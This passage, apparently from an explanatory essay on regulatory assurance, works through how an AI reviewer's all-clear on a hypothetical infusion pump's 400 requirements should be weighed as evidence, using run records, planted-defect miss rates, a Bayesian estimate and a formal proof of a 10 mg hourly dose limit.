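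The case is weak evidence about how AI would work in a well-run company. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. A company with those problems might have written poor procedures without AI. However, the letter establishes that drug makers cannot defend themselves by blaming an AI agent.

### The pump's all-clear with no record

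Suppose the pump manufacturer's file contains one sentence, "None of the 400 requirements permits an overdose", and a note that an AI reviewer wrote it. This is an all-clear, so the only direct way to check it is to read all the requirements. Without a run record, nobody can tell whether the model received all 400 or how many runs came before this one.

The assessor should not admit the sentence, even as supporting evidence. It might be right, but nobody can tell how much weight it deserves. The manufacturer can keep it on file as part of the project's history. Questioning the original engineer cannot fully recover the missing details, so the manufacturer has to run the review again with a proper record or have an engineer do the work.

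### The same all-clear with a record and varying runs

Now suppose the manufacturer sends all 400 requirements to the model, keeps a complete record, and plans 200 runs with a maximum acceptable disagreement rate of 5%. As before, 198 runs give an all-clear and two flag requirement 212. The upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is then about 3.1%, which is below the planned maximum.

The assessor can't admit the all-clear yet, because the two objections are findings that nobody has checked. An engineer reads requirement 212 and finds no minimum wait. Requirement 88 caps the total dose, but the engineer finds that it covers only doses a nurse has programmed. The objection is correct, so the all-clear is false and the 198 runs that agreed with it provide no evidence of safety.

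The manufacturer adds a minimum wait to requirement 212 and runs the review another 200 times on the new text. This time every run gives an all-clear. In a separate test, the reviewer misses 6 of 60 planted defects. A claim about fatal overdoses should not rest on a reviewer that misses one defect in ten, however consistent its results are, so the new all-clear serves only as supporting evidence.

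Supporting evidence can still be worth a lot. Suppose that after an engineer's own careful review there is a 20% chance that a defect remains. If the AI reviewer would miss it 10% of the time and never raises false alarms, its all-clear lowers that chance to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

The true figure is probably higher, because a defect that got past a careful engineer is likely to be harder than the planted ones.

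### The same all-clear with an independent check

In the last version, the manufacturer also looks for a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer. Before any AI model receives the task, a clinician and an engineer write down a property the pump must have. For this drug, it must not deliver more than 10 mg in any 60-minute period. An engineer then translates the requirements that affect the dose into a formal model, and a proof checker determines whether the property follows from that model.

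The proof fails under the original requirement 212 because extra doses can follow one another without a break. The pump delivers 3 mg an hour in the background, and each extra dose adds 2 mg over five minutes. A patient who requests another dose as soon as the last one ends can receive 12 in an hour, which brings the total to 27 mg. The new wording requires a 15-minute wait after each dose. Extra doses can then start no more than once every 20 minutes, so any 60 minutes contains at most three doses' worth, or 6 mg. With the background delivery, the maximum is 9 mg, and the checker accepts the proof.

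The assessor can accept this proof alone as evidence that the formal model keeps the hourly total within 10 mg. It makes no difference whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, how many attempts it took, or whether the AI model still exists. The manufacturer has to keep the formal model, the proof and the checker.

The proof doesn't cover the original claim about all 400 requirements. People still have to confirm that the formal model matches the requirements and that 10 mg is a safe limit for the patients who will use the pump. Also, if a nurse entered the wrong drug concentration, the pump could deliver an overdose while its software counted a safe number of milligrams.

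For those questions, an engineer does the independent check, starting from the hazard and reading all 400 requirements before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. The claim then rests on the engineer's review and, for the hourly total, on the proof. The safety case includes the AI reviewer's all-clear as supporting evidence, along with the reviewer's 10% miss rate and the record of every run, including the two that found the defect in requirement 212.
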